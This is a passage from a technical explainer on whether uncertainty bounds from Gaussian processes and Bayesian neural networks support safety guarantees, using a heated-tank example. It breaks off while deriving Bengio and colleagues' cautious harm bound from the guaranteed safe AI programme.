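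The theorem behind the bound gives a separate 99% guarantee, over the noise, for each kernel fixed in advance. It doesn't cover a kernel chosen because it fits the same noisy readings best. Most papers on safe control handle this by assuming the kernel is known. In *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems*, Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (2026) design a controller that keeps a system with n learned components inside a safe set with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the failure level for each component. They explain that engineers typically choose the kernel's settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, then keep them fixed when computing the bounds. Their theorem is valid when the kernel and a norm bound are known for every component, but fitting a kernel to the data doesn't satisfy the assumption that it is known.

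The assumption is hard to remove because the frequentist reading has no probability distribution over the kernel's settings. Capone and colleagues therefore see no straightforward way to include the engineer's uncertainty about those settings in the bound.

Raising the norm bound B may not help either. A single bump of height 1 and width 1 has a norm of 1 under the kernel with ℓ = 1, but an infinite norm under the kernel with ℓ = 3. If the true function is such a bump and the fitted ℓ is 3, no value of B satisfies the theorem's condition.

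### What theory predicts

Much of the theory concerns a simplified problem called the Gaussian white noise model. The data are the function's Fourier coefficients, each with independent noise of variance 1/n, so n acts as a sample size. In this setting, Szabó and colleagues (2015) found that intervals still miss some functions when the smoothness is chosen from the data. Pion and Vazquez (2025) note in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* that uniform coverage fails over a Sobolev class, a set of functions with a given degree of smoothness. The estimates still approach the true function at nearly the best possible rate, and correct coverage can be recovered for a suitably regular subset of the functions.

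The squared-exponential kernel does worse. *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors* (Hadji and Szabó, 2019) studies a close approximation to it in the white noise model. The credible set is a ball containing all functions within a certain root-mean-square distance of the posterior mean, and it holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability. A function is "self-similar" if its i-th coefficient stays between two fixed multiples of i^−(s+½) for some smoothness s. For every such function, the probability that the ball contains it tends to zero as n grows. Enlarging the ball by a factor that grows more slowly than √(ln n) does not change this.

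The fit fails because the fitted model is too smooth, so the ball shrinks faster than the error. Hadji and Szabó prove that enlarging the ball by a constant factor is enough for analytic functions, whose coefficients shrink exponentially. The squared-exponential kernel describes these functions well, but they are a much smaller class, and engineers seldom have grounds to assume that a machine's response belongs to it.

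They also simulated ordinary regression, with readings at random inputs and noise of variance ½. The true function had Fourier coefficients i^(−3/2) cos(i). In 100 repetitions, they counted how often the 95% interval contained the function's value at each of three inputs. The function reaches its maximum at the second input.

| Method | Readings | x = 0.25 | x = 0.3188 (peak) | x = 0.75 | Average width |
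|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood fit | 100 | 84% | 1% | 98% | 0.40 |
| Likelihood fit | 1,000 | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Likelihood fit, intervals widened by ln n | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Likelihood fit, scaling parameter multiplied by ln n | 1,000 | 97% | 50% | 98% | 0.43 |

More data made the coverage worse at x = 0.25, and at the peak the interval almost never contained the function. If the function were the temperature of the tank, it would come closest to the limit at the peak. An engineer who checked the intervals only at x = 0.75 would have found nothing wrong.

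Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020) prove something more reassuring in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation of Deterministic Functions*, but for a different setting. The readings are exact, the kernel is a Matérn or similar one, and the likelihood chooses only the overall scale s, while the length scale stays fixed. For N readings, the best scale is

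s² = yᵀK⁻¹y / N

The numerator is the smallest squared norm of any function that passes through the readings. Fitting s multiplies every error bar by s, so surprising readings now widen the intervals. In the tank example with ℓ = 1, exact readings of 1 at setting 0 and −1 at setting 0.1 give s = 14, while readings of 1 at both settings give s = 0.71.

Karvonen and colleagues show that the ratio of the true error to the stated standard deviation grows at most in proportion to √N, where N is the number of readings, provided the readings cover the range evenly enough. This holds even if the kernel assumes the wrong smoothness. The ratio could therefore rise about tenfold between 100 readings and 10,000, though it may never get near that bound. With a fixed scale instead of a fitted one, the overconfidence can grow faster. Still, an engineer who uses β = 2 throughout has no protection against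 a ratio that keeps growing, however slowly. The result also doesn't extend to fitting several settings together, as most applications require.

### Tests of a region of length scales

Instead of trusting one fitted length, Capone and colleagues build a bound that covers a whole region of them. They start with a prior over ℓ and update it on the data, then find an interval from ℓ′ to ℓ″ that contains ℓ with posterior probability 1 − δ. They use the error bar for the shortest length, ℓ′, and multiply it by

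√(ℓ″/ℓ′) · (b + 2‖y‖/R)

Here b is a multiplier that would be valid, with failure level ρ, for every length scale in the interval if the engineer knew which one was correct. ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared readings, and R is the standard deviation of the noise. The second term in the bracket allows for how much the predictions differ between length scales. The bound holds at all inputs at once with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ) if the function is drawn from a Gaussian process whose length scale is drawn from the prior.

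For the tank with one reading, lengths from 1 to 3 and b = 2, the multiplier is 1.73 × 22, or 38. At setting 1, the bound would allow an error of about 300 °C. Capone and colleagues also found their factor too large to use. In their experiments, they replaced it with √2 for every method and kept only the wider error bar from the shortest length. The experiments therefore test a rule of thumb inspired by the theorem, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

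They compared this rule with two Gaussian processes on four data sets. One had settings fitted by likelihood, and the other was fully Bayesian, averaging its predictions over the posterior for the settings. They repeated most tests 100 times, and the tests on Sarcos, a set of robot-arm data, ten times. The table gives the share of test points outside the interval in some of these tests.

| Data set and training size | Likelihood fit | Fully Bayesian | Shortest length in the region |
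|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Wine quality, 1,000 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Sarcos, 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos, 10,000 | 97% | not tested | 1% |

In a normal distribution, 16% of values lie more than √2 standard deviations from the mean, so the likelihood fit was overcautious on the wine data and badly overconfident on the robot arm. Some of the misses may be due to noise, because the test points were noisy readings and the error bar formula leaves noise out. The score also measures only misses, not interval width, so it favours methods with wider intervals. Even so, the method with the widest intervals of the three missed more than a third of the Boston test points with 450 training points.

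The control test used a simulated one-link robot arm with a motor, ten training readings and 100 random starting positions. The controller was supposed to bring the tracking error below a chosen value. It succeeded with error bars from the region of length scales, but not with the other two kinds. In this design, larger error bars lead directly to stronger corrections. The test shows that larger error bars helped with ten readings, but it can't show whether they were the right size.

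### Recalibrating the intervals

Another approach keeps the fitted model's predictions and corrects the width of its intervals using data held out from the fit. In *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023) fit one Gaussian process for the prediction and choose a second set of kernel settings for the intervals. They look for the settings that give the narrowest intervals that still put the required share of held-out points on the correct side of each limit. If a limit is meant to have a share p of new readings below it, the true share is within 1/(N + 1) of p, averaged over inputs, where N is the number of held-out points. With 99 points, a 95% upper limit would be correct to within one percentage point. This result holds even if the Gaussian process describes the data poorly.

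On seven public data sets, the uncorrected 95% intervals were wider than those of every recalibration method. They averaged 7.4 on the Boston data, against 1.4 after a simple rescaling of the error bars and 0.76 with the new method. On concrete-strength data the figures were 11, 2.5 and 0.93. So likelihood fitting produced intervals several times too wide, whereas in the 2022 tests on the same Boston data its intervals were too narrow. The two papers divide the data differently, and the later one includes the noise in its error bars, which may explain much of the difference. An engineer who knows only that the settings were fitted by likelihood can't tell whether the error bars are too wide or too narrow.

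A supplement to the 2023 paper compares the two methods when both are meant to produce intervals that contain every point. On the Boston data, the older method missed 0.02% of points with an average interval width of 28.3, while the newer one missed 0.38% with an average width of 1.2. The newer method is better for most forecasting, but a safety bound that is supposed to hold everywhere fails if it misses even one point.

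Pion and Vazquez study exact readings of a fixed function, such as the output of a computer simulation. They define coverage through a design measure μ, a probability distribution from which they draw the inputs. Once the data are in hand, the coverage of an interval C(x) is

μ({x : f(x) ∈ C(x)})

which is simply the share of inputs, weighted by μ, at which the interval contains the function. They chose this definition because an experiment can test it. At a single input, a normal distribution allows any value at all, so one reading can't prove it wrong, but thousands of fresh inputs can show that a "95%" interval holds at only 88% of them.

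A test on the Goldstein–Price function, a standard test function with two inputs, compared likelihood-fitted kernel settings with many random choices. The fitted settings gave accurate predictions but poor calibration. A larger comparison used six functions, with 20 readings per input dimension, 4,000 test inputs and 100 repetitions. The fitted model's 95% intervals covered between 88% and 100% of inputs, depending on the function. They were too narrow for four functions, about right for one and too wide for one.

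Both repairs use leave-one-out errors, which are computed by removing one reading, predicting it from the others, and dividing the error by the predicted standard deviation. One repair fits a more flexible bell-shaped distribution to these scaled errors, using a deliberately wide version. Its 95% intervals covered 93% to 97% of inputs across the six functions. The method has no model-free coverage guarantee, because it assumes that the chosen family of distributions fits the scaled errors and that leave-one-out errors resemble future ones.

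The other repair is a form of conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from the ranking of past errors. Its average coverage is exact if the kernel's settings come from separate data. If the engineer fits the settings on the same readings, the old points have influenced the kernel and the new one has not, so the points are no longer exchangeable and the exact guarantee no longer holds. On a difficult function with six inputs, reusing the data noticeably reduced coverage when there were few readings, but the effect had nearly disappeared at about 120 readings. Splitting the data preserves the guarantee but can make predictions less accurate. With 30 readings, using half of them only to fit the settings raised the typical prediction error from 0.39 to 1.11.

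The repairs make quite different promises, and most of them concern an average.

| Repair | What it promises | At every input at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the credible ball by a multiple of ln n | In the white noise model, coverage tends to 100% for functions whose fine detail follows from their coarser detail | No, it limits the root-mean-square error |
| Multiply the fitted scaling parameter by ln n and enlarge the ball by a constant | The same, for self-similar functions | No, it limits the root-mean-square error |
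| Average over the kernel's settings | Correct probabilities on average over functions and settings drawn from the prior | Not with ordinary intervals, which treat one input at a time |
| Use a region of length scales | Probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ), for functions and settings drawn from the prior | Yes, with the full multiplier |
| Recalibrate on held-out points | Nearly the stated coverage for a new random reading | No |
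| Use conformal prediction with left-out points | Exact coverage for a new random reading, if the settings come from other data | No |

### Why average coverage does not make a safe set

If a dial has 1,000 settings and the intervals have 95% coverage averaged over those settings, the intervals may be wrong at 50 of them, and all 50 could lie near the temperature limit. Minimising interval width while meeting an averaged target does not prevent this. SafeOpt needs all 1,000 intervals to be right, because it may try any setting whose lower bound looks safe.

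Pion and Vazquez use an example to show how little an average can guarantee. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true function equals c everywhere. At input x, the model predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean c + z(x), where z(x) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability x. The model is absurd, since its mean runs from minus infinity to plus infinity while the function is flat, but it is perfectly calibrated at every level. For example, its 95% interval contains c exactly when x is between 0.025 and 0.975, which is 95% of the inputs.

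Suppose the tank has this model and c = −1, so the liquid reaches 85 °C at every setting. The engineer admits the settings whose whole 95% interval lies above 0, which are those with x above about 0.9985, or 0.15% of the dial. All of them are unsafe, although the intervals have exactly 95% coverage.

No real fit would be this bad, but the selection effect does occur in practice. A search for safe settings picks out those where the model is optimistic, and some of them look safe only because the model is wrong there. The failure rate among the selected settings can be far higher than the rate over randomly chosen settings, which is the rate a recalibration method controls.

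An engineer who needs a bound at every setting does better to choose a short length scale in advance than to fit ℓ. Making ℓ too long is the more serious error because it can make the norm infinite, as with the bump above. If ℓ is too short by a factor of c, the norm of a function of one variable rises by a factor of at most √c, according to a lemma that Capone and colleagues take from earlier work by Bull. For example, a function with norm 10 at ℓ = 3 has a norm of at most 17.3 at ℓ = 1. A shorter length scale also widens the error bars and slows the search, and the engineer still has to find a value for B.

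## Bayesian neural networks: what their posterior probabilities certify

Unlike a Gaussian process, a neural network does not require the engineer to choose or fit a kernel. It passes its inputs through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, until the outputs match the data. An ordinary network gives one prediction with no error bar, while a Bayesian neural network gives a distribution of predictions. Researchers have computed certificates from such distributions for an aircraft collision-avoidance task and for a simulated vehicle that steers around obstacles.

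### A distribution over networks

Write f^w(x) for the output of a network with weights w at input x. For the tank, x is the heater setting and f^w(x) is the predicted safety margin, in units of 10 °C. The engineer starts with a prior p(w), usually an independent normal distribution with mean zero for each weight. Given data D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

and the prediction for a new outcome y averages over all possible networks:

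p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The variance of this prediction combines the noise that the networks predict in the outcome, often called aleatoric uncertainty, with the variation among their predicted means, which is the epistemic uncertainty. If the means vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 and every network predicts noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, the total standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, or 5 °C. More batches would shrink the 0.3 but not the 0.4.

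Few engineers have prior beliefs about individual weights. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that the prior that matters is the one over functions, which depends on both the prior over weights and the network's architecture. An engineer who knows how fast the tank heats up still has to translate that knowledge into a prior over weights, much as they would have to translate it into a value for the norm bound B.

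### What the approximations do to the spread

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so every practical method approximates the posterior, and the choice of method affects how wide the approximation is.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle moving over a surface defined by the posterior and records its positions, each of which is a set of network weights. If it runs for long enough, the recorded weights are draws from the exact posterior. For an image classifier with 20 layers, Izmailov, Vikram and their co-workers needed about 70,000 small steps per draw, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. About 9% of the predicted probabilities still missed a common threshold for convergence. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the draws and found that separate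 runs differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image. These draws are the best available reference, but they may not represent the exact posterior.

Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. This tends to make the spread too small. For two weights with posterior standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the best-fitting independent normals each have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.99²), or about 0.14. If a prediction depends on the sum of the two weights, its error bar is ten times too small. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, restore some of the lost correlations by building the weights from a smaller number of shared factors. Their method is often better calibrated than independent normals, though ensembles can still do better on data like the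 training data.

Monte Carlo dropout trains a single network and switches off a random subset of its units each time it makes a prediction. It uses the variation between repeated predictions as its measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose 100 units each contribute 0.01 to a predicted margin of 1. Switching off 10% of them at random, and scaling up the rest to keep the average the same, gives a standard deviation of 0.033, while switching off 50% gives 0.1. For given weights, the spread therefore depends on the dropout rate and not on how many readings the network was trained on.

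A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points, and its epistemic uncertainty is their disagreement. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues note in *JUCAL* (2026) that this disagreement depends on the learning rate, the strength of regularisation and whether each network sees all the data. Engineers usually choose these settings without considering disagreement, so there is little reason to expect the networks to disagree by the right amount.

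Izmailov and colleagues measured how far each method's predicted probabilities were from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.115 for an ensemble of 50 networks, 0.136 for standard variational inference and 0.190 for a single network. Separate Monte Carlo runs differed from one another by 0.074. Many researchers do not regard ensembles as Bayesian, yet the ensemble's predictions were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than the predictions from variational inference were.

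### Adding up the posterior mass of safe weights

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, turn a posterior over weights into a certificate. The engineer chooses a region T of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs. For the tank, T could be all heater settings from 4 to 5, and S all margins above 0. The quantity of interest is

P_safe(T, S) = P( f^w(x) ∈ S for every x in T | D )

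Only the weights are random here. The heater settings have no distribution, and a network counts as safe only if its output is acceptable at every setting in T. This avoids the weakness of the averaged coverage in the last section, under which a small share of bad settings could all lie near the limit.

The method computes a lower bound on P_safe in four steps:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and build a box around it by letting each weight vary within an interval.
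2. Pass the whole region T and the whole box through the network, layer by layer, keeping a lower and an upper limit for each unit. For example, an input between 4 and 5 times a weight between 0.2 and 0.3 gives a value between 0.8 and 1.5.
3. Keep the box if the final limits lie inside S. Every network in the box is then provably safe for every input in T.
4. Repeat many times, remove any overlaps between boxes, and add up the posterior probability of the boxes that remain.

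The sum can't exceed P_safe, because it includes only networks proven safe. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also collects boxes of provably unsafe weights. Subtracting their total probability from 1 gives an upper bound on P_safe.

Wicker and colleagues tried the method on a network that advises a pilot to climb, descend or take no action when another aircraft approaches. It had 512 hidden units and gave the right advice in 91% of test cases. They checked four properties, for example that "descend" is the top advisory everywhere in a given region of inputs. The lower bounds ranged from 0.97 to 0.9999, and each took about 12 minutes or less to compute. The bounds can be higher than 91% because that figure is an average over all kinds of test case. In another test, on images of handwritten digits, an output was acceptable if it kept the model's own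 predicted digit. A high bound there means small changes to the image are unlikely to change the prediction, even if the prediction is wrong.

High safety bounds require a narrow posterior. The advisory network has four inputs, nine outputs and 7,177 weights. A single box that holds 97% of an independent normal posterior must extend about 4.6 standard deviations to each side in every weight. The proof then has to cover networks in which all 7,177 weights are that far from their means at once, in the worst combination. Using many small boxes doesn't help, because a box that extends two standard deviations each way holds at most about 10⁻¹⁴⁵ of the posterior. The proof can succeed only if the standard deviations are tiny compared with the weight changes that would affect the advice, and variational inference tends to underestimate the standard deviations.

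### From one prediction to a whole run

*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to a controlled system that must reach a goal within a fixed number of steps without entering an unsafe state. The extended method divides the states into small cells and works backwards from the last step, where cells in the goal get the value 1 and all others get 0. At each earlier step, a safe cell's value is a lower bound on the average value of the cells the system could move to next. A cell's value at the first step is a lower bound on the probability of success from that cell.

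They tested this on a simulated vehicle with two position and two velocity variables. For one obstacle layout, they used two versions of the posterior. The table compares a controller learned by trial and error with one chosen to maximise the certified bound.

| Controller | Posterior | Successful simulated runs | Average certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Variational inference | 83% | 0.399 |
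| Learned | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 79% | 0.212 |
| Chosen for the bound | Variational inference | 100% | 0.762 |
| Chosen for the bound | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 94% | 0.789 |

The variational posterior had five to ten times less epistemic uncertainty and, for the learned controllers, gave a bound 1.88 times as high, although the success rates were similar. Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher bound to the lower uncertainty and mention that variational inference is known to underestimate uncertainty. An engineer who picked the approximation with the best certificate would have picked the one more likely to be overconfident. The gap between the bounds nearly disappeared for the controllers chosen for their bounds. The bounds are averages over all states, so comparing them with the success rates can't show whether a bound held at any particular state.

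A low bound doesn't necessarily mean the system is dangerous either. The average bound fell from 0.811 for a one-layer network to 0.621 for a three-layer network. Drawing more samples from the same three-layer posterior raised it to 0.867, so the earlier calculation had missed many safe networks.

The method also draws new weights at every time step, as is common in this field, although a real system's physics doesn't change at every step. Suppose the posterior is evenly split between a tank that warms by 1 °C per step and one that cools by 1 °C per step. The chance that the real tank warms by 25 °C within 100 steps is then 50%. A model that redraws the weights at each step switches at random between warming and cooling, and gives a chance of only 1.2%. Redrawing can also make the estimate too high. If 1% of the posterior consists of networks that fail at every step and the rest never fail,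 the chance of failure is 1%, but redrawing the weights at each of 100 steps gives 63%.

### When posterior mass equals a failure rate

If the tank's certificate is P_safe ≥ 0.97, it means that at least 97% of the posterior probability is on networks that predict a positive margin at every setting from 4 to 5. Like the credible bounds on the tank's peak temperature, it bounds a real failure rate only on average over the tanks that the prior describes, and only if the noise model is right and the computed posterior matches the exact one. If no choice of weights describes the tank, the bound can fail even on average, as the next section explains.

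The certificate also leaves out noise in the outcome, because it covers only the network's output. A network that predicts a margin of 0.1 with noise of 0.4 counts as safe, although those predictions imply that 40% of batches will overheat. The reach-avoid method does include noise.

Heiss and colleagues write that Bayesian neural networks would be well calibrated if the true prior were known, but that in practice the prior is often unknown or wrong. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), similarly describes Bayesian learning as a best-effort method with only "empirical reliability". Even with an imperfect prior, the certificates would be good enough for an engineer if at most 3% of the systems certified at 97% turned out to be unsafe. Experiments can partly test whether the certificates are calibrated in this sense.

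### Calibration on familiar data

These models are well calibrated on data similar to the training data. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers group the predictions by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps. Izmailov and colleagues report values between 0.024 and 0.029, depending on the prior, for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Its stated confidence was therefore off by less than three percentage points on average, and about 87% of its answers were correct.

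On CIFAR-10, their Bayesian neural network classified 89.6% of test images correctly, against 83.4% for a single network. The single network was very overconfident, while all the Bayesian approximations and the ensemble were right more often than their confidence implied. The ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated, even though Hamiltonian Monte Carlo came closer to the exact posterior. The Bayesian network was also slightly better than an ensemble at recognising images from a different dataset. Huang likewise finds Bayesian networks better calibrated than ordinary ones on familiar data.

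These measures are averages over the whole range of confidence, but a safety certificate depends on the extreme end of that range. If a model assigned each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a 0.01% chance of error, the expected number of errors would be one, and zero or three would not be unusual. A test of this size can't distinguish a true failure rate of 0.01% from one of 0.02%, so it gives little support to a certificate of 0.9999.

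Wager, Moustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*, compared three kinds of model that use a material's chemical composition to predict its Curie temperature, above which it loses its permanent magnetism. They repeated the test with ten random splits of the data, holding out 30% each time. The calibration error here is the average gap, across all coverage levels, between an interval's stated and actual coverage.

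| Uncertainty estimate | Calibration error | Typical stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout network, total | 0.039 | 123 K |
| Dropout network, noise only | 0.055 | 117 K |
| Dropout network, epistemic only | 0.256 | 36 K |
| Gaussian process | 0.099 | 159 K |
| Bagged random forests | 0.254 | 45 K |

The dropout network made the least accurate predictions, with a typical error of 156 K against 123 K for the Gaussian process, but its total uncertainty was the best calibrated. This is a good reason to use such models when an engineer needs a well-calibrated range more than a precise number. The Gaussian process's intervals were too wide, and the forests' intervals were much too narrow.

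The network's epistemic intervals were also much too narrow. This is partly expected, because the test values contain noise that epistemic intervals don't cover, but a rough calculation suggests that noise isn't the only cause. If the noise is 117 K, it leaves √(156² − 117²), or about 103 K, of the 156 K error unexplained, which is nearly three times the stated 36 K. The network may instead have underestimated the noise, and the two errors would be hard to tell apart with this data. The posterior-mass certificate from 2020 uses only the epistemic uncertainty, so good calibration of the total uncertainty is not evidence that the certificate is reliable.

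### Dead pixels

The experiments that showed how accurate these models can be also revealed their best-known failure. The researchers tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images corrupted with noise, blur and other effects at five levels of intensity.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images, average |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
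| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

The Bayesian network lost all of its advantage over the single network and did far worse on some corruptions. On the most heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

These figures measure accuracy, and a model could be wrong more often yet still be well calibrated if its confidence fell to match. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) also examined calibration in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, using a smaller network. On average across the corruptions, the Bayesian network was better calibrated than a single network, but under heavy corruption it was much worse calibrated than an ensemble. With the strongest pixelation and with impulse noise, which replaces random pixels, it was also worse calibrated than the single network.

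Their explanation starts with pixels that are black in every training image, such as those in the corners of pictures of handwritten digits. A black pixel has the value 0, so the network multiplies its weight by 0, and the weight has no effect on any training prediction. Call this weight v and all the others u. The likelihood then depends only on u, and if the prior treats v as independent of u, the posterior is

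p(u, v | D) ∝ [ p(D | u) p(u) ] × p(v)

The data have changed the distribution of u, but v will keep its prior distribution as long as that pixel is black in every image, however many images the engineer collects.

Suppose a faulty camera makes 50 such pixels light up with intensity 1. This adds the sum of 50 independent random weights to the input of each first-layer unit. If the prior standard deviation is α, the sum has a standard deviation of √50 α, or about 7α, which is 0.71 for the α = 0.1 used in the digit experiments. Averaging over many networks does not cancel these random contributions, as it would in a model that is linear in its weights, because the units are not linear. A typical unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so for a unit whose input would have been 0, the average output rises from 0 to 0.28.

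Ordinary training looks for the single most probable set of weights, which puts v at the peak of its prior, usually 0. The newly lit pixels then have no effect on the output of the trained network, or of an ensemble of such networks.

Izmailov and colleagues prove the same result for any fixed linear relation between the inputs, not only for inputs that are always zero. If a tank has two thermometers that always agree during training, the data determine how the network responds to both rising together, but not how it responds to a difference between them. If one thermometer later drifted, the prediction would change randomly. The researchers confirmed the effect on the digit images by adding noise in the directions in which the training images vary least. The Bayesian network's accuracy dropped, while the single network was hardly affected.

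A lack of data leaves weights untested in the same way. With only 50 training images of digits, the Bayesian network was right 53% of the time and the single network 66%. With 1,000 images, both were right about 90% of the time. A safe search starts with few readings, which is when the prior matters most. Ordinary test data also don't help much in choosing α, because the earlier study found good accuracy over a wide range of prior variances, yet the disturbance from untested inputs grows in proportion to α.

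Whether the approximations are safer than the exact posterior depends on the system. Corner pixels are irrelevant to which digit an image shows, so setting their weights to 0 is a good guess. But suppose the tank's network has 50 inputs from leak sensors, all of which read 0 in every training batch. A single network or an ensemble would confidently predict the same temperature with or without a leak. The exact posterior would give widely varying predictions, which better reflects the lack of training data on leaks. If the engineer included leaks in the region T, many of the sampled networks would probably fail the check, and the certificate would be low or absent.

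The proposed remedy has the same limitation. It is a prior that gives first-layer weights a small variance in directions in which the training inputs barely change. This prior improved accuracy on most corruptions and matched ensembles in calibration. It relies on the assumption that untested inputs matter little, and the engineer at the tank would need a separate reason to believe that about leaks.

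### Scaling the two kinds of uncertainty separately

The noise and epistemic estimates can be wrong by different amounts, so a single correction for the total can't repair both. Suppose the tank's outcome noise is 1 everywhere and the model estimates it correctly. Epistemic error is almost zero at familiar settings, but at rarely used settings it is 2 and the model puts it at 0.5. The total at the rare settings should be √5 ≈ 2.24, but the model gives √1.25 ≈ 1.12, half as much. If most of the held-out readings come from familiar settings, a correction fitted to all of them will be close to 1 and leave the intervals at the rare settings half as wide as they need to be.

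Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, therefore fit two factors to held-out data. Around a prediction f(x), their interval is

f(x) ± (γ₁ × noise estimate + γ₂ × epistemic estimate)

For each candidate ratio γ₂/γ₁, they find the smallest γ₁ that covers the required share of held-out points. They then keep the ratio with the best score on a measure that penalises both missed points and wide intervals. On 17 public data sets, with ten random splits of each, the intervals kept their stated coverage and were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those of two methods that each used only one kind of uncertainty.

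Heiss and colleagues do the same for classification, with one constant for the confidence of each network in an ensemble and another for the disagreement between networks. On text classification tasks, this reduced the size of the prediction sets by up to 20%. An ensemble of five networks corrected this way could outperform an ensemble of up to 50 networks with a single correction. The method works on ensembles but extends easily to Bayesian neural networks.

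Such a correction can change a certificate considerably. If the predicted margin at a setting is 1 with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.4, a normal posterior gives a 99.4% probability that the mean margin is positive. If held-out data show that the epistemic standard deviation should be twice as large, the probability falls to 89%. But the held-out data come from the same batches as the training data, so they contain no leaks either. The factor γ₂ reflects how wrong the epistemic estimate was at settings the engineer has tried. Applying it to a leaking tank assumes that the estimate is wrong by the same factor there.

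## Bounding harm when the true model may be missing

When a Bayesian neural network gives a 97% safety certificate, up to 3% of the posterior is on networks that may be unsafe, and the real tank may behave like one of them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious rule. The engineer keeps every hypothesis about the world that the data have not made very implausible, and allows an action only if its probability of harm is low under all of them. The resulting bound holds for the true hypothesis, not only on average over a population of tanks, provided that the true hypothesis was among those the engineer started with.

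### The guaranteed safe AI programme

The proposal is part of guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss serious failures and conditions change after the tests. They want each system to come with a quantitative guarantee instead.

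Such a guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability of a violation, relative to the world model. The definition also requires the world model to cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification.

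Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 is no world model, and level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, a machine-learned distribution covers many possible causal models, and engineers can test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts fully audit the models, and level 4 requires a formal proof that a model is a sound simplification of physical laws. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. A learned posterior over hypotheses, such as the one Bengio and colleagues use, belongs at level 2, although their paper concentrates on the verifier.

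### Why the truth stays plausible

Suppose the posterior gives 95% probability to hypotheses under which opening a valve is harmless, and 5% to a hypothesis under which it causes harm half the time. The average risk under the posterior is 2.5%, but if the last hypothesis is true, the risk is 50%. Taking the highest risk under any plausible hypothesis avoids this underestimate. The engineer then needs to know how implausible a hypothesis must be before it is safe to drop.

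The answer comes from tracking W = 1/P(truth | data), the inverse of the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. Suppose the true overheating rate is 10% of batches, the only rival hypothesis is 30%, and both start with probability ½, so W = 2. If the next batch overheats, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis falls to 0.25 and W rises to 4. If it doesn't, that probability rises to 0.5625 and W falls to 1.78. The true probability of overheating is 10%, so the average new value of W is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1.78 = 2, the same as before.

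This works for any number of hypotheses. After an outcome z, Bayes' rule gives

W_new = Σⱼ P(j | data) Pⱼ(z) / [ P(truth | data) P_truth(z) ]

The average of the new W over outcomes generated by the truth is the sum over z of P_truth(z) times the new W. The factor P_truth(z) cancels. Each hypothesis's probabilities sum to 1 over the outcomes, and the posterior sums to 1 over the hypotheses, so the average is 1/P(truth | data), the old W. The average can be lower if the truth rules out some outcomes. W is therefore a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average.

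Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, says that a non-negative supermartingale has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. In the same way, a gambler in a fair game has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(truth | data) ≥ δ · P(truth) at all times

The engineer now ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. That combined probability is never more than 1, so if α is smaller than δP(truth), the truth stays in the set. It follows that

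P(harm | action, truth) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, hypothesis) in the set

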